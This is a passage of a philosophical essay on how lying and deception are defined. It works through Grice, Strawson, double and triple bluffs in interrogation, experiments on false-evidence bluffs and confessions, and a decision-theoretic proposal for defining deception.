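To lie is to assert something that one believes to be false or not true. Mahon's *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying* gives the example of John Profumo, who told the House of Commons in 1963 that there was no impropriety in his acquaintance with Christine Keeler. Profumo lied, because he had had an affair with Keeler and expected the members to think he was being truthful, not joking.

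Both conditions concern what the speaker believes, not what she intends. Fallis concludes that, on this definition, people lie only if they expect to deceive someone about their own beliefs. That doesn't quite follow, because a woman may think her brother has every reason to trust her and still expect him not to, since he is unreasonably suspicious of everyone.

Maximilian lies on this definition, provided he thinks Alessandro has no inkling of his suspicions. Chisholm and Feehan also point out that someone can assert p without aiming to cause a belief in p, for example when she knows her hearer already believes it. *On the connection between lying, asserting, and intending to cause beliefs* (Krstić 2025) attributes to them and several later writers a simpler argument that is hard to reconcile with this point. According to that argument, asserting requires intending to give one's hearer a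 reason to believe what one says, and liars assert what they believe is false, so liars always intend their hearers to believe a falsehood. Maximilian does intend Alessandro to believe a falsehood, but it is about Maximilian's own beliefs, and he has no hope of giving Alessandro a reason to believe what he says.

Simpson (1992) argues in *Lying, Liars and Language* that a liar has three deceptive aims. She intends to deceive her hearer about some matter, such as whether it is raining, by deceiving him about what she believes. She intends to do that by insincerely invoking his trust.

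Simpson explains the third aim with an example. Alice and Bruce know that Clive can overhear them. Alice tells Bruce that there are no police on the road, which both of them know to be false. She intends Clive to believe it because he thinks that she does. If c is Clive, I(a, B(c, p)) and I(a, B(c, B(a, p))) both hold, so Alice has both of the intentions that Frankfurt requires. Yet she hasn't lied to Clive, because she has given him no reason to think that she is presenting her belief to him. The missing intention is fifth order:

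I(a, B(c, I(a, B(c, B(a, p)))))

That is, Alice does not intend Clive to believe that she intends him to believe that she believes p. A speaker who does intend this is trying to establish what Simpson calls "open sincerity". She wants both parties to recognise that she believes p and that she means the hearer to realise it. The traditional definition excludes Alice more simply, for the same reason that it excludes Mickey, who makes his call for the FBI to overhear. But Simpson's account helps explain why it matters whom she addresses.

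Written in symbols, though, the third aim looks less deceptive than the other two. The liar wants her hearer to believe that she intends him to think she believes p, and she does intend this. An honest speaker has the same aim. Simpson grants that such openness is not trustworthy in itself. It invokes trust only because people share an expectation that someone who openly presents a belief to them really holds it, and the liar takes advantage of that expectation. This is why Simpson considers lying a kind of betrayal. The liar appeals to her hearer as a person and then uses the appeal against him.

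Charles Fried describes the betrayal as a broken promise. He holds that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, so a liar makes a promise and breaks it at the same moment. Paul Faulkner describes the betrayal in terms of telling. A speaker a tells a hearer b that p if a intends b to believe p, and intends b to believe it because b recognises that intention. The first intention is I(a, B(b, p)). The second is that b believe p because B(b, I(a, B(b, p))). A lie is a telling in which the speaker believes that p is false.

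Faulkner allows that a speaker can tell someone something by only implying it, if the implication is clear enough. Mary might therefore be a liar on Faulkner's view, even though her remark about Valentino's mononucleosis was true.

Maximilian's case is a problem for all three writers' definitions, because he does not intend Alessandro to believe that there are no informants. The encyclopedia amends the definitions so that intending to deceive someone about what the speaker believes is enough for lying, and Mahon presumes that Faulkner would accept the change. Even then, none of the three would call Sarah a liar, because she is only pretending to invoke Andrew's trust. People who attempt some double and triple bluffs also only pretend to invoke trust.

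### The thief and the notorious liar

In his lectures on ethics, Kant imagines that a thief seizes him by the throat and demands to know where he keeps his money. Kant replies that he has none. He says this isn't a lie, because the thief knows he has no right to demand the truth. Chisholm and Feehan agree, but for a different reason. The victim doesn't think the thief is justified in believing him, so the victim hasn't asserted anything.

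Mahon objects that the same reasoning would apply to the murderer who comes to the door and asks where one's friend is. Kenneth Kemp and Thomas Sullivan accept this consequence, saying that the murderer's question creates a situation in which no answer could be a lie. Mahon finds this highly problematic, and it is hard to disagree, since even the friend hiding upstairs, grateful for a false answer, might well call it a lie. Fried rejected Chisholm and Feehan's definition at least partly because of such cases, which he regarded as justified lies.

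Alan Strudler replies differently, by distinguishing between being trustworthy and being credible. The thief knows that his victim is not his friend, but he also knows that the victim is frightened and may get hurt if caught lying. So the thief may have good reason to believe the answer. If the victim realises this, he meets Chisholm and Feehan's conditions and can lie.

This saves their definition from an implausible result, but it undermines their claim that lying is essentially a breach of faith. A thief who believes what his victim says is relying on his threat, much as a customs officer relies on the penalties for a false declaration. Strudler's distinction also counts against Simpson, who says that people who "lie" to their enemies in war are only uttering untruths, because a situation that rules out trust also rules out deceiving the enemy about what one believes. If the thief can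 find his victim credible without trusting him, then such deception is possible without trust. Simpson could still reserve the word "lie" for betrayals of trust, but he could no longer say that the other cases involve no deception.

Carson objects that, on Chisholm and Feehan's definition, a notoriously dishonest person cannot lie to people who he knows distrust him. Suppose a gambler has borrowed money from his sister under six different pretexts and now says that he needs more for the dentist. He knows that she distrusts him and that she is right to. He therefore doesn't believe that she is justified in believing him, so under the definition he has asserted nothing and has not lied. The definition thus implies that lying to her so often has made him unable to lie to her, which is very odd.

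Simpson can avoid this result, because he says a liar must invoke her hearer's trust but need not gain it. He distinguishes three degrees of success. A lie succeeds fully if the hearer believes what the liar says. It succeeds in part if the hearer thinks the liar is sincere but mistaken. The speaker has still lied if the hearer recognises that she is presenting herself as sincere but doesn't believe her. The gambler's sister is in this last position.

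But Simpson also says that a liar must intend the hearer to accept her sincerity. If nobody can intend what she does not expect to achieve, the gambler lacks this intention. The encyclopedia uses the same principle against Carson's own account, which says that a liar must warrant, or guarantee, the truth of what she says. Carson says that warranting a statement presupposes using it to invite or influence belief. If the gambler is sure that his sister will take no notice, it is hard to see how he warrants anything, so Carson seems to face his own objection.

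The principle about intention seems too strong. A footballer can intend to score from the halfway line while thinking that he will probably miss. If the gambler thinks there is even a small chance that his sister will believe him, he can intend her to. The only remaining case is the liar who is certain that he will fail, and it's less clear what he is doing when he speaks.

### Meaning something and planting evidence

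Faulkner's account of telling closely resembles Grice's definition of meaning something by an utterance. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, begins by distinguishing natural from nonnatural meaning. If spots mean measles, which is natural meaning, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell have nonnatural meaning, and they can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. Grice wanted to explain nonnatural meaning in terms of what people intend.

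Grice first suggests that someone means p by an action if she intends it to make an audience believe p. But suppose she leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will believe that B is the murderer. She does not thereby mean that B is the murderer. Grice therefore adds that she must also intend the audience to recognise her intention. This excludes the handkerchief case, because she wants the detective to think that B dropped it.

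When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist on a charger, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he intends this. But he isn't telling her that John is dead, because she can see it for herself. Having both intentions is therefore not enough for telling someone something.

Grice finds the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. He imagines showing Mr X a photograph of another man being unduly familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident, so it makes little difference whether he recognises why Grice is showing it to him. A drawing of the same scene is different. Unless Mr X realises that Grice is trying to inform him of something, he may take it for a doodle. So Grice adds his third condition. When the intended response is a belief, the three are:

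1. I(a, B(b, p))
2. I(a, B(b, I(a, B(b, p))))
3. a intends that b believe p at least partly because b recognises the first intention.

The comparison also separates two ways of deceiving Mr X. If Grice doctored the photograph, Mr X would be relying on the picture because he believed it recorded a real event, as with the handkerchief. If Grice drew something that had never happened, Mr X would be relying on Grice, as he would if Grice told him a lie.

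Grice also says that the speaker assumes there is some chance that recognition of his intention will help produce the belief. Assuming some chance is weaker than expecting success, and it fits the case of the gambler, who has only a slim hope that his sister will believe him because he is telling her.

### Strawson's hidden intention

In *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, Strawson (1964) argued that Grice's three conditions are not enough. In his counterexample, a man arranges convincing-looking evidence that p where a woman is bound to see it. He knows that she is watching him arrange it, but she does not know that he knows.

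Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a house with a cellar that floods. A friend paints a tidemark on the cellar wall while she watches. She knows the mark is fake because she saw him paint it. But she works out that he wants her to believe that the cellar floods, and she thinks he wouldn't want this unless it were true. So she believes it, as he planned.

The friend meets all three of Grice's conditions. He intends her to believe that the cellar floods, intends her to recognise that intention, and intends her to form the belief because she recognises it. Yet he hasn't told her that the cellar floods. She thinks she has caught him trying to get her to believe it by stealth. Strawson therefore adds a fourth condition, that the speaker must intend the audience to recognise the second intention:

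I(a, B(b, I(a, B(b, I(a, B(b, p))))))

The friend does not have this sixth-order intention, because he wants her to think that he doesn't know she is there.

A variant of Strawson's example is also a problem for Faulkner's account. Suppose that the cellar is dry and the friend wants to buy the house himself. He says into a telephone, "The cellar floods every winter." He knows that the woman is listening and can see that the telephone is unplugged, but she doesn't know that he knows this. She realises that he is staging the call for her benefit, trusts his motives, and believes him. He has uttered something he believes to be false, intending her to believe it because she recognises that he wants her to. Faulkner's conditions imply that he has told her that the cellar floods, and so lied to her, but it seems more accurate to say that he has deceived her with a performance. Simpson's account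 gives the better result, because the friend is not trying to be openly sincere with her.

Strawson left open whether his fourth condition was sufficient, and one can construct a case in which it isn't. Suppose the woman on the cellar stairs catches her friend's eye in a mirror, and so knows he has seen her. He notices that she knows, but she doesn't realise he has noticed. He can now intend her to recognise that he wants her to see what he is up to, which satisfies Strawson's condition. But he is still keeping something about his plan from her. A fifth condition would deal with this case, but one could then construct another that met the fifth condition and not a sixth.

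Stephen Schiffer, in a book also called *Meaning* (1972), took this regress seriously but used the idea of mutual knowledge to argue that it was harmless. Two people mutually know something if each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on endlessly. If they sit facing each other with a lit candle between them, they mutually know that there is a candle on the table. Neither has to think through an endless list to know this, because people can know things they have never thought about. Schiffer remarked that every philosophy don at Oxford presumably knows that his maternal grandmother was never married to Mussolini, though few of them can ever have thought about it. On his account, a speaker must intend to make her intentions mutual knowledge. The woman in the cellar and her friend don't have mutual knowledge of what he is doing as long as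 he stays one step ahead of her, however many times they catch each other's eye.

Even if people can know endlessly many things without thinking about them, it is less obvious that a speaker can intend endlessly many things. In *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969), Grice instead proposed a single negative condition. Under this condition, a speaker must not intend the audience to rely on some step in their reasoning while also intending them to think that he means them not to rely on it. The friend breaks this rule because he intends the woman to rely on the fact that he staged the evidence, but wants her to think that he means her to take it as genuine. The rule also excludes the mirror version, without requiring intentions of the sixth order or higher.

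A ban on all concealed intentions would go too far, because liars have them and still mean something by what they say. Grice's rule excludes only intentions to mislead the hearer about how she is supposed to reach her conclusion. A man who lies about the rain conceals his disbelief, but he wants his hearer to rely on his apparent sincerity and to think that he wants this.

### Intentions that must be recognised and intentions that must stay hidden

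The man who plants B's handkerchief and the man who draws Mr X a picture both want someone to form a belief. The handkerchief plan will fail if the detective recognises the intention behind it, whereas the drawing will probably fail unless Mr X recognises why it was made. This contrast helps define deception and trickery because it concerns how an attempt to influence someone works as well as what it aims at. Some writers go further and treat concealment as a mark of trickery.

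Many intentions are of neither kind. Mr X will react to a genuine photograph in much the same way whether or not he knows why he is seeing it. Grice also imagines getting rid of a greedy visitor by throwing a pound note out of the window. The visitor may realise why Grice threw it and still go after the money. Grice contrasts this with pointing to the door, which works because the visitor recognises that he is supposed to leave.

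Hiding an intention isn't always dishonest, either. *Paul Grice*, a memoir of the philosopher, mentions secretly leaving conclusive evidence where someone will find it, much as the father did with the broken china.

An ordinary liar wants her hearer to recognise that she is trying to inform him, and wants to hide that she is trying to misinform him. Donald Davidson thought the only intentions a liar must have are to represent himself as believing what he does not, and to hide this intention from his hearer. Simpson agrees that the liar must intend to hide this, but thinks Davidson leaves out the intention that the hearer accept the liar's sincerity. Without that intention, Simpson says, someone is only pretending to lie.

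Krstić (2021) describes a lie that involves no hiding. Pinocchio has a murderer, Tony, in his house and doesn't want the police to think he is protecting Tony. He tells them, "Tony definitely isn't in my house," and intends them to work out from his growing nose that Tony is there. He also intends them to realise that he is lying, and why. Krstić concludes that Pinocchio lies without intending to deceive anyone. One could reply that Pinocchio is speaking in code, like a servant who says "Madam is not at home" to a visitor who knows this means she doesn't want to see him. But the servant's words have an accepted second meaning, while Pinocchio's plan works only if the police take his words literally and see that they are false. That makes it more plausible that he is lying.

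If Pinocchio is lying, a liar need not hide anything, but someone who means to deceive must still hide something. Simpson suggests that intentional deception can succeed only if the deceiver's intention and her view of the facts remain hidden from the target. Sarah's scheme is a counterexample. Andrew knows from Charlie that Sarah doesn't believe in the takeover bid, and when she tells him about it, he can see that she wants him to believe in it. He still believes in it, because he trusts Charlie and thinks Sarah is wrong. Sarah does have to hide from him that she sent Charlie.

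## Interrogation cases: lies, bluffs and double bluffs

Sarah could exploit Andrew's distrust because she knew about it. In an interrogation, both sides normally expect deceit from the start. The prisoner has information his captors want and a reason to mislead them. They know he has that reason, and he knows they know, so he can plan his answer around their suspicion.

The sociologist Erving Goffman called this kind of exchange "strategic interaction". Each party must make a move that matters to everyone involved, and chooses it knowing that the others are trying to predict it. Gramigna (2020), in *Imagining others*, builds on this idea to argue that a deceiver must correctly anticipate how his target will reason in order to succeed.

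When friends talk, a speaker who says something false usually wants her hearer to believe it, and a true answer usually informs the hearer. Under interrogation, a false answer can lead the captors to the truth, and a true one can mislead them. Interrogation cases are therefore useful because they can reveal differences between definitions that agree about friendly conversation, as the case of Kant's thief did.

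### A lie that turns out to be true

In Sartre's short story *The Wall*, set during the Spanish Civil War, the Fascists have sentenced Pablo Ibbieta to death. His guards ask him where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. But Gris really is in the cemetery. The Fascists arrest him there and release Ibbieta.

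According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ibbieta lied to his guards but did not deceive them about where Gris was. Let p be "Gris is in the cemetery", with Ibbieta as a and the guards as b. Ibbieta believed that p was false, B(a, ¬p), and intended the guards to believe p, I(a, B(b, p)). His answer made them believe it, B(b, p). The case meets every condition in the traditional definition of deceiving except the condition that p is false, because Gris was in fact in the cemetery.

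A dictionary definition of lying, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive", leads to a different conclusion. Ibbieta's statement was true, so by that definition he didn't lie. A defender could say that he only tried to lie, just as a dealer who sells a genuine painting he believes is a forgery has only tried to sell a forgery. But then whether Ibbieta lied depends on Gris's movements, which neither Ibbieta nor the guards knew about when he spoke. If the guards had been friends who relied on his honesty, he could hardly have excused himself by pointing out that Gris happened to be there.

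Whether Ibbieta deceives the guards does depend on where Gris is. If Gris had reached the cemetery an hour after Ibbieta answered, the guards would have held a false belief for that hour, and Ibbieta would have deceived them.

Ibbieta probably did deceive them about something else. He led them to think that he believed Gris was in the cemetery, so B(b, B(a, p)) holds, and this belief is false. It is hard to see how he could have hoped to convince them without intending this. They are also unlikely to discover their mistake, because finding Gris in the cemetery seems to confirm that Ibbieta was honest. Any claim that he deceived his guards therefore has to specify what he deceived them about.

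### A true answer that misleads

A prisoner can also deceive his captors by telling the truth. The best-known example comes from a psychological test. For *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*, Happé (1994) wrote 24 short "Strange Stories" to study how well autistic people understand the thoughts and feelings behind what others say. After each story, she asked whether what the character said was true and why the character said it. Two of the stories involve a double bluff, telling someone the truth while expecting her to take it for a lie.

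*A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* (Hao and Liu, 2016) reproduces one of these stories. The Red army has captured a Blue soldier and wants to know where his army's tanks are. The Reds know the tanks are either by the sea or in the mountains. They also know the prisoner wants to save his army, so they are certain he will lie. The tanks are in the mountains, and the prisoner, who is brave and clever, says so.

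He believes what he says, so he hasn't lied on the traditional definition. But he intends his captors to conclude that the tanks are by the sea. If they do, he has deceived them, because he meant his answer to give them a belief he knows is false. He has also deceived them into thinking that he believes the tanks are there.

This differs from a palter such as Mary's remark about Valentino's mononucleosis. Mary wanted John to believe what she said and infer something false from it, whereas the prisoner wants his captors to disbelieve him. His plan also relies on there being only two places the tanks could be. If there were five, captors who rejected his answer would rule out the right place but would still have four others to search. He would have misled them without giving them a definite false belief about where the tanks were.

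Some writers would still call him a liar. The encyclopedia cites J. A. Barnes, who counts any statement made with an intention to deceive as a lie, even a truthful one. This definition is awkward here because, if the captors come back from the sea and accuse the prisoner of lying, he can reply that he told them exactly where the tanks were.

The test results suggest that some people find it hard to understand that a true answer can be meant to deceive. Mazza, Pino and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative Differences in Attribution of Mental States to Other People in Autism*, gave an Italian adaptation of the stories to 166 people. When asked whether what the character in the double bluff said was true, 3 of 63 students answered wrongly, compared with 7 of 44 autistic people and 21 of 59 people who had recently had a first episode of psychosis. Some of those who answered wrongly may have assumed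 that anyone trying to deceive must be saying something false, though they may also have lost track of the story.

Explaining why the prisoner said it is a different task. A child who replies "because that's where they are" is treating the prisoner as honest. Hao and Liu gave full marks only for answers that explicitly mentioned the right mental states. Among their 204 participants in Beijing, scores on this story rose from childhood to early adulthood, though the difference only approached statistical significance, and were lower again among people in their sixties.

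Augustine had already described two speakers who use a hearer's distrust. In the version Gramigna quotes, bandits are waiting on a road, and a man knows that his friend doesn't trust him. He is afraid that the friend will take that road, so he says there are no bandits there, expecting the friend to conclude that there are. The second man wants a distrustful acquaintance to fall into the bandits' hands, so he truthfully says that bandits are on the road, expecting not to be believed. Augustine asks which of the two is lying.

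On the traditional definition, neither speaker is lying. The kind speaker says something he believes is false but doesn't intend his friend to believe it. The malicious speaker intends to deceive but says something he believes is true. This seems right about the malicious speaker, who uses the same method as the Blue prisoner.

The kind speaker leads his friend to the truth about the bandits by deceiving him about the speaker's intentions. The friend has to believe, falsely, that the speaker is trying to send him into danger. On Newey's broad definition, which requires only an untruthful statement made to cause some false belief, the kind speaker lies. Pinocchio's case is different because the police were meant to see through his lie, which Krstić calls a "tell-tale" lie.

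### Pinsk, Minsk and the triple bluff

The encyclopedia retells a joke, reputedly Freud's favourite, about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar. He explains that Pavel is only saying "Pinsk" to make Trofim think Pavel is going to Minsk, when Pavel really is going to Pinsk.

Trofim is accusing Pavel of a double bluff. Even if Trofim is right about Pavel's intentions, he is wrong to call Pavel a liar, since he admits that Pavel told him the truth. He may also be wrong about the intentions, because a man going to Pinsk with nothing to hide would give the same answer.

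Now suppose that Pavel is going to Minsk and can foresee how Trofim will reason. He says "Pinsk". Trofim suspects a double bluff and concludes that Pavel is going to Pinsk. This is a triple bluff, in which the speaker says something false to a target he expects to suspect a double bluff. Trofim's suspicion leads him to believe what Pavel says, just as a completely trusting man would have done.

Each further bluff requires more nesting. Let p be whatever the speaker says. To tell a plain lie, he needs only the second-order intention I(a, B(b, p)). A target who expects a plain lie credits him with that intention, so her suspicion is third order:

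B(b, I(a, B(b, p)))

A double bluffer has to expect this suspicion, which makes his own belief fourth order:

B(a, B(b, I(a, B(b, p))))

A target who suspects a double bluff thinks the speaker has that fourth-order belief, so her suspicion is fifth order. A triple bluffer expects this suspicion, which is a sixth-order belief. Each further bluff adds two mental states, because the target has to suspect the previous bluff and the speaker has to anticipate her suspicion.

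The table gives the lowest order each plan seems to need, assuming the target reasons about the speaker's intentions. Its verdicts follow the traditional definitions and concern the tanks, Gris or the bandits, not what the speaker believes or intends. In the three tank cases, the tanks are in the mountains.

| Case | What the speaker says | What he expects the target to infer | Order | Verdict if the target infers it |
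|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | "The tanks are by the sea" | They are by the sea, because he says so | Second | Both a lie and a deception |
| Ibbieta's answer | "Gris is in the cemetery" | Gris is there, because he says so | Second | A lie but not a deception |
| Double bluff | "The tanks are in the mountains" | He is lying, so they are by the sea | Fourth | A deception but not a lie |
| Augustine's kind speaker | "There are no bandits" | He is lying, so there are bandits | Fourth | Neither |
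| Triple bluff | "The tanks are by the sea" | He is telling the truth so that we will disbelieve it, so they are by the sea | Sixth | Both a lie and a deception |

Psychologists count orders differently. Happé classes the double-bluff tasks in another part of her study as second order. A participant can solve such a task by working out that the prisoner thinks his captors think he will lie. This counts as only two thoughts because it leaves out the participant's own belief and treats "he will lie" as a single behaviour. Lying also involves an intention about someone's belief, and counting that intention raises the order.

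The captors could also reach the right location without considering the prisoner's intentions. If they had found that prisoners nearly always give the wrong location, they might reverse whatever they hear, as a sailor might with a compass that points south. A prisoner who knows this can double-bluff them by telling the truth, without supposing that they have any view about his intentions. Dennett's advice to ascribe the lowest order of intentionality that explains the behaviour applies to interrogators as well as to dogs.

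A bluffer also has to judge correctly how suspicious his target is. If the Blue prisoner's captors had trusted him, his double bluff would have told them where the tanks were. A triple bluff depends less on this judgment, since it works both on a captor who suspects a double bluff and on one who suspects nothing. If the trusting captor believes that the tanks are by the sea, the prisoner has still deceived him, because the traditional definition of deceiving requires the prisoner to intend the false belief but doesn't require the captor to reason as the prisoner expected. In principle the bluffs could continue forever, though game theorists have models in which players stop after a few steps.

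Definitions of lying also disagree about the triple bluff. It satisfies the traditional definition and also Frankfurt's, because the speaker wants his captors to think he believes what he says. But Faulkner requires a liar to intend his hearer to believe him because she sees that he wants her to, and the triple bluffer wants his captors to think he hopes they will disbelieve him. This seems a poor reason to deny that he is lying, since he has told them something he knows to be false so that they will believe it.

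### A line of German poetry

In *What Is a Speech Act?* (1965), John Searle described a prisoner who neither lies nor tells the truth. Italian troops capture an American soldier in the Second World War, and he wants them to think he is a German soldier so that they will let him go. He doesn't know enough German or Italian to say so, but he remembers one line of a German poem from school, which means "Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?" He recites it, hoping that the Italians know no German and will think he is telling them he is a German soldier.

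If the Italians believe that the soldier is German, he has deceived them. But it would be odd to say that he meant "I am a German soldier" by a question about lemon trees. This is a problem for Grice's analysis, since the soldier wants them to recognise what he is trying to make them believe, and to believe it for that reason. Searle concluded that meaning something by one's words depends on convention as well as intention. The speaker must intend the hearer to recognise his purpose through her knowledge of what the words mean.

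The friend who painted the tidemark in the cellar wanted the woman to misunderstand how she was supposed to reach her conclusion. The soldier, by contrast, wants the Italians to rely on what they think his words mean, and he wants them to think that he wants this. He hides the fact that his words mean something else.

When someone really means something by her words, it normally helps if her hearer knows the language, but the soldier's plan would fail if any of the Italians knew German. One could reply on Grice's behalf that the line of poetry works as a gesture, since a man who shared no language with his captors could surely mean that he was a German soldier by pointing to himself and giving a German salute. But the Italians would have to understand the salute, whereas the soldier relies on their not understanding the line.

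Whether the soldier lies depends on what counts as making a statement. On Chisholm and Feehan's definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, someone states p only if he believes that his words have a standard use for expressing p and intends his hearer to think he is using them that way. The soldier knows that his line isn't standardly used to say that he is German, so he hasn't stated that he is and hasn't lied. If he had misremembered his lessons and believed that the line meant "I am a German soldier", he would have lied. His knowledge of German makes no difference to whether he deceives the Italians, because they would hear the same sounds and form the same false belief in either case.

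They could also reach that belief without thinking about what he was telling them, by reasoning that he speaks German and is therefore probably German. His German would then be misleading evidence, like a police uniform on someone who isn't an officer, and he would deceive them much as Kant's householder deceived the thief.

### When the interrogator misleads the suspect

Interrogators also mislead the people they question. In the United States, police may lawfully tell a suspect that they have evidence against him, such as a fingerprint or an eyewitness, when they don't. Psychologists who study interrogation call a milder tactic the bluff. The interrogator says that there is evidence still to examine, such as blood from the scene that police have sent to a laboratory, but doesn't say that it implicates the suspect.

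Supporters of the bluff expect it to frighten only the guilty. An innocent person knows that the blood can't be his, so he should have nothing to fear from the test. The psychologist Saul Kassin suggested that the bluff might instead make innocent people more likely to confess. An exhausted suspect who expects the test to clear him later may see little harm in confessing now.

Jennifer Perillo and Kassin tested this suggestion in three experiments with psychology students. In the first, each student sat next to a woman who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters, and typed the letters she read out. The experimenter had warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. After about a minute it crashed anyway, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key, then wrote out a confession for the student to sign.

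The analysis covered 71 students, in five groups of 13 to 15. When the reader said she had been too busy to notice anything, 27% signed a confession. When she falsely claimed to have seen the student hit the key, 79% signed. In the bluff group, 87% signed after the experimenter said that a server in another room had recorded every keystroke, but that she couldn't check it until she found her professor, who had the password. Using the false claim and the bluff together produced no more confessions than using the bluff alone. In another group, the reader said the student's hands had been nowhere near the key, and 36% still signed.

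The second experiment compared the bluff with no tactic, using 38 students in two groups of 19. Perillo and Kassin report that 74% signed after the bluff and 47% without it. The 47% seems to be a mistake, since their total of 22 confessions and their statistical test both fit 8 students out of 19, or 42%. Even at 42%, the difference is barely statistically significant, so the first experiment is much stronger evidence. But the second included interviews about why people had signed. Three quarters of those who confessed after the bluff mentioned the bluff as a reason, typically because they expected the record to show that they hadn't pressed the key.

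A student who reasons in this way knows that she didn't press the key. The experimenter falsely tells her that a server has recorded every keystroke, so she infers that the recording will not show her pressing it. If she also assumes that people will believe the recording over her signature, she can conclude that signing will do her little lasting harm. Her reasoning contains no fallacy, but it depends on her being innocent, since a guilty student would expect the recording to convict her.

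False evidence can give an innocent person a false belief about what she did. In an earlier version of the experiment, by Kassin and Katherine Kiechel in 1996, a false witness raised the proportion of students who signed from 48% to 94%, and the proportion who came to believe that they had hit the key from 12% to 55%. The bluff usually doesn't create this belief. In Perillo and Kassin's second experiment, nobody who signed had become convinced of her own guilt.

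On the traditional definition, the experimenter still deceives the students by telling them about a server that doesn't exist. But their belief that the server exists isn't the one their confessions express. It is also unclear whether the students lie. They sign a statement they believe is false, but many expect the recording to correct it, so they may not intend anyone to go on believing it.

The third experiment included guilty people. Students worked on some questionnaires alone and others in pairs. In half the sessions, the partner, who again worked for the experimenters, got the student to help her when helping was against the rules. The experimenter later accused every student of cheating. She also told half of them that a hidden camera had recorded the session, but that the technician who could open the file wouldn't be in for several hours.

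The analysis covered 59 students. Without the bluff, 87% of the guilty students and none of the innocent ones confessed. With it, 93% of the guilty and 50% of the innocent did. The bluff made a confession much weaker evidence of guilt, because guilty students were then less than twice as likely as innocent ones to confess. The experiment could not show how much the bluff increases confessions from guilty suspects, since nearly all the guilty students confessed without it.

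One detail of the procedure weakens the result for innocent students. If someone in the bluff group refused to sign, the experimenter asked again and said that if the recording showed she hadn't cheated, she obviously wouldn't get into trouble. That nearly states the conclusion the students were supposed to reach for themselves, so some of them may have signed because of this assurance rather than anything they inferred from the camera.

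The students' explanations also show that the same expectation can lead to opposite decisions. Of the innocent students who heard the bluff, 88% of those who confessed and 75% of those who refused mentioned it as a reason. Someone who is sure that the recording will clear her may sign to get the interview over with, or may see no need to sign. Another participant recognised the intention behind the bluff and refused because she thought that the experimenter had invented the evidence to make her confess.

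John E. Reid and Associates' *Research Review* objects that the experiments ignored the legal limits on interrogation and used a scenario that no authority in the field recommends. The firm trains interrogators, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that losing credit for an experiment is very different from facing a murder charge. Still, Kassin got the hypothesis from real suspects. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) review research prompted by many cases in which innocent people confessed to the police and were wrongly convicted.

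Police questioned one such suspect, Jeffrey Deskovic, for six hours about a rape and murder, and told him that they had collected DNA from the scene for testing. He confessed, and later explained that he had believed in the justice system and thought it would all be fine in the end. The DNA test excluded him, but prosecutors tried him anyway and a jury convicted him. He spent about 16 years in prison before the DNA led to the real killer.

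The police told Deskovic the truth about the DNA, but he wrongly assumed that the result would protect him from his own confession. If the officers didn't intend him to believe this, they didn't deceive him about it, at least on the traditional definition. Yet a true statement about a test and a made-up one can lead an innocent suspect through the same reasoning to the same confession, so he may be just as badly misled whether or not anyone has lied to him.

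### Evidence that an all-knowing ally would remove

A proposal on an online forum defines deception entirely by its effect on the decision-maker. A police officer has to decide whether to convict a murder suspect. She gets 1 if she convicts a guilty suspect or lets an innocent one go, and −1 otherwise. The suspect gets 1 if she lets him go and −1 if she convicts him, whether or not he is guilty.

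The proposal adds an imaginary observer called Judy. She wants the officer to decide correctly, and she knows whether the suspect is guilty and how every observation will affect the officer's decision. An observation is deceptive if Judy would prefer the officer to decide without having seen it. Judy only says which observations she would remove. If she actually removed them, the officer might learn to draw conclusions from the gaps.

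Let q be the probability that the officer convicts. If the suspect is guilty, the officer's expected payoff is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. Suppose that q would be 0.5 without an alibi, so her expected payoff would be 0. The suspect's false alibi reduces q to 0.2 and her expected payoff to −0.6. Judy would remove the alibi, so it is deceptive, as one would expect.

If the suspect is innocent, the officer's expected payoff is (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. Suppose the suspect truthfully admits that he was the last person seen with the victim, and this raises q from 0.5 to 0.7. The officer's expected payoff falls from 0 to −0.4. Judy would remove the admission, so it too counts as deceptive, even though it was honest and against the suspect's own interest.

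An innocent suspect's lie can have the opposite result. If he is ashamed of where he was and invents an alibi that reduces q from 0.5 to 0.3, the officer's expected payoff rises to 0.4, and Judy would keep the alibi. On this definition the alibi isn't deceptive, even though he intentionally gave the officer a false belief about where he was.

The definition does better with the prisoners. An all-knowing ally of the Red army would remove the Blue soldier's true answer, because it sends the Reds to the sea. An ally of Ibbieta's guards would keep his lie, because it leads them to Gris. These verdicts match the traditional definition's verdicts about the tanks and about Gris, but they match because of where the captors end up looking. Judy doesn't need to know what either prisoner intended.

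Judging observations by removing them causes a further difficulty when several have the same effect. Suppose that two friends of a guilty suspect each give him the same false alibi, and either friend's story alone would reduce q from 0.5 to 0.2. Removing one story changes nothing, so neither is deceptive on its own. Removing both raises the officer's expected payoff from −0.6 to 0, so the two together are deceptive. The proposal allows a set of observations to be deceptive when no smaller part of it is. But it is strange that each friend can deny deceiving the officer by pointing out that the other told the same story, since each told a lie that was enough to mislead her.

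Judy's verdicts also depend on how well the officer reasons. If the officer decides more or less at random, Judy will classify observations as deceptive more or less at random. The author suggests that this would happen less if the officer learned after each case whether she had decided correctly. Even then, if the first few guilty suspects happened to yawn and scratch their ears, she might form the superstition that these are signs of guilt, and an innocent man's yawn would then count as deceptive.

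The author admits that the definition ignores whether the suspect is knowingly lying, and doubts that any single definition can cover both that and the effect on the officer. The effect may well matter more for the officer's purposes, but people often care about honesty as well as results. In a commenter's example, Alice wrongly believes there is an invisible dragon in her garage. Bob tells her, falsely, that dragons cannot stand the smell of motor oil. Alice remembers the puddle of oil under her car and stops believing in the dragon. Judy would keep Bob's remark, but Alice might reasonably want Bob never to lie to her, even when his lies make her beliefs more accurate.

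## Defining trickery by the use made of the target's reasoning

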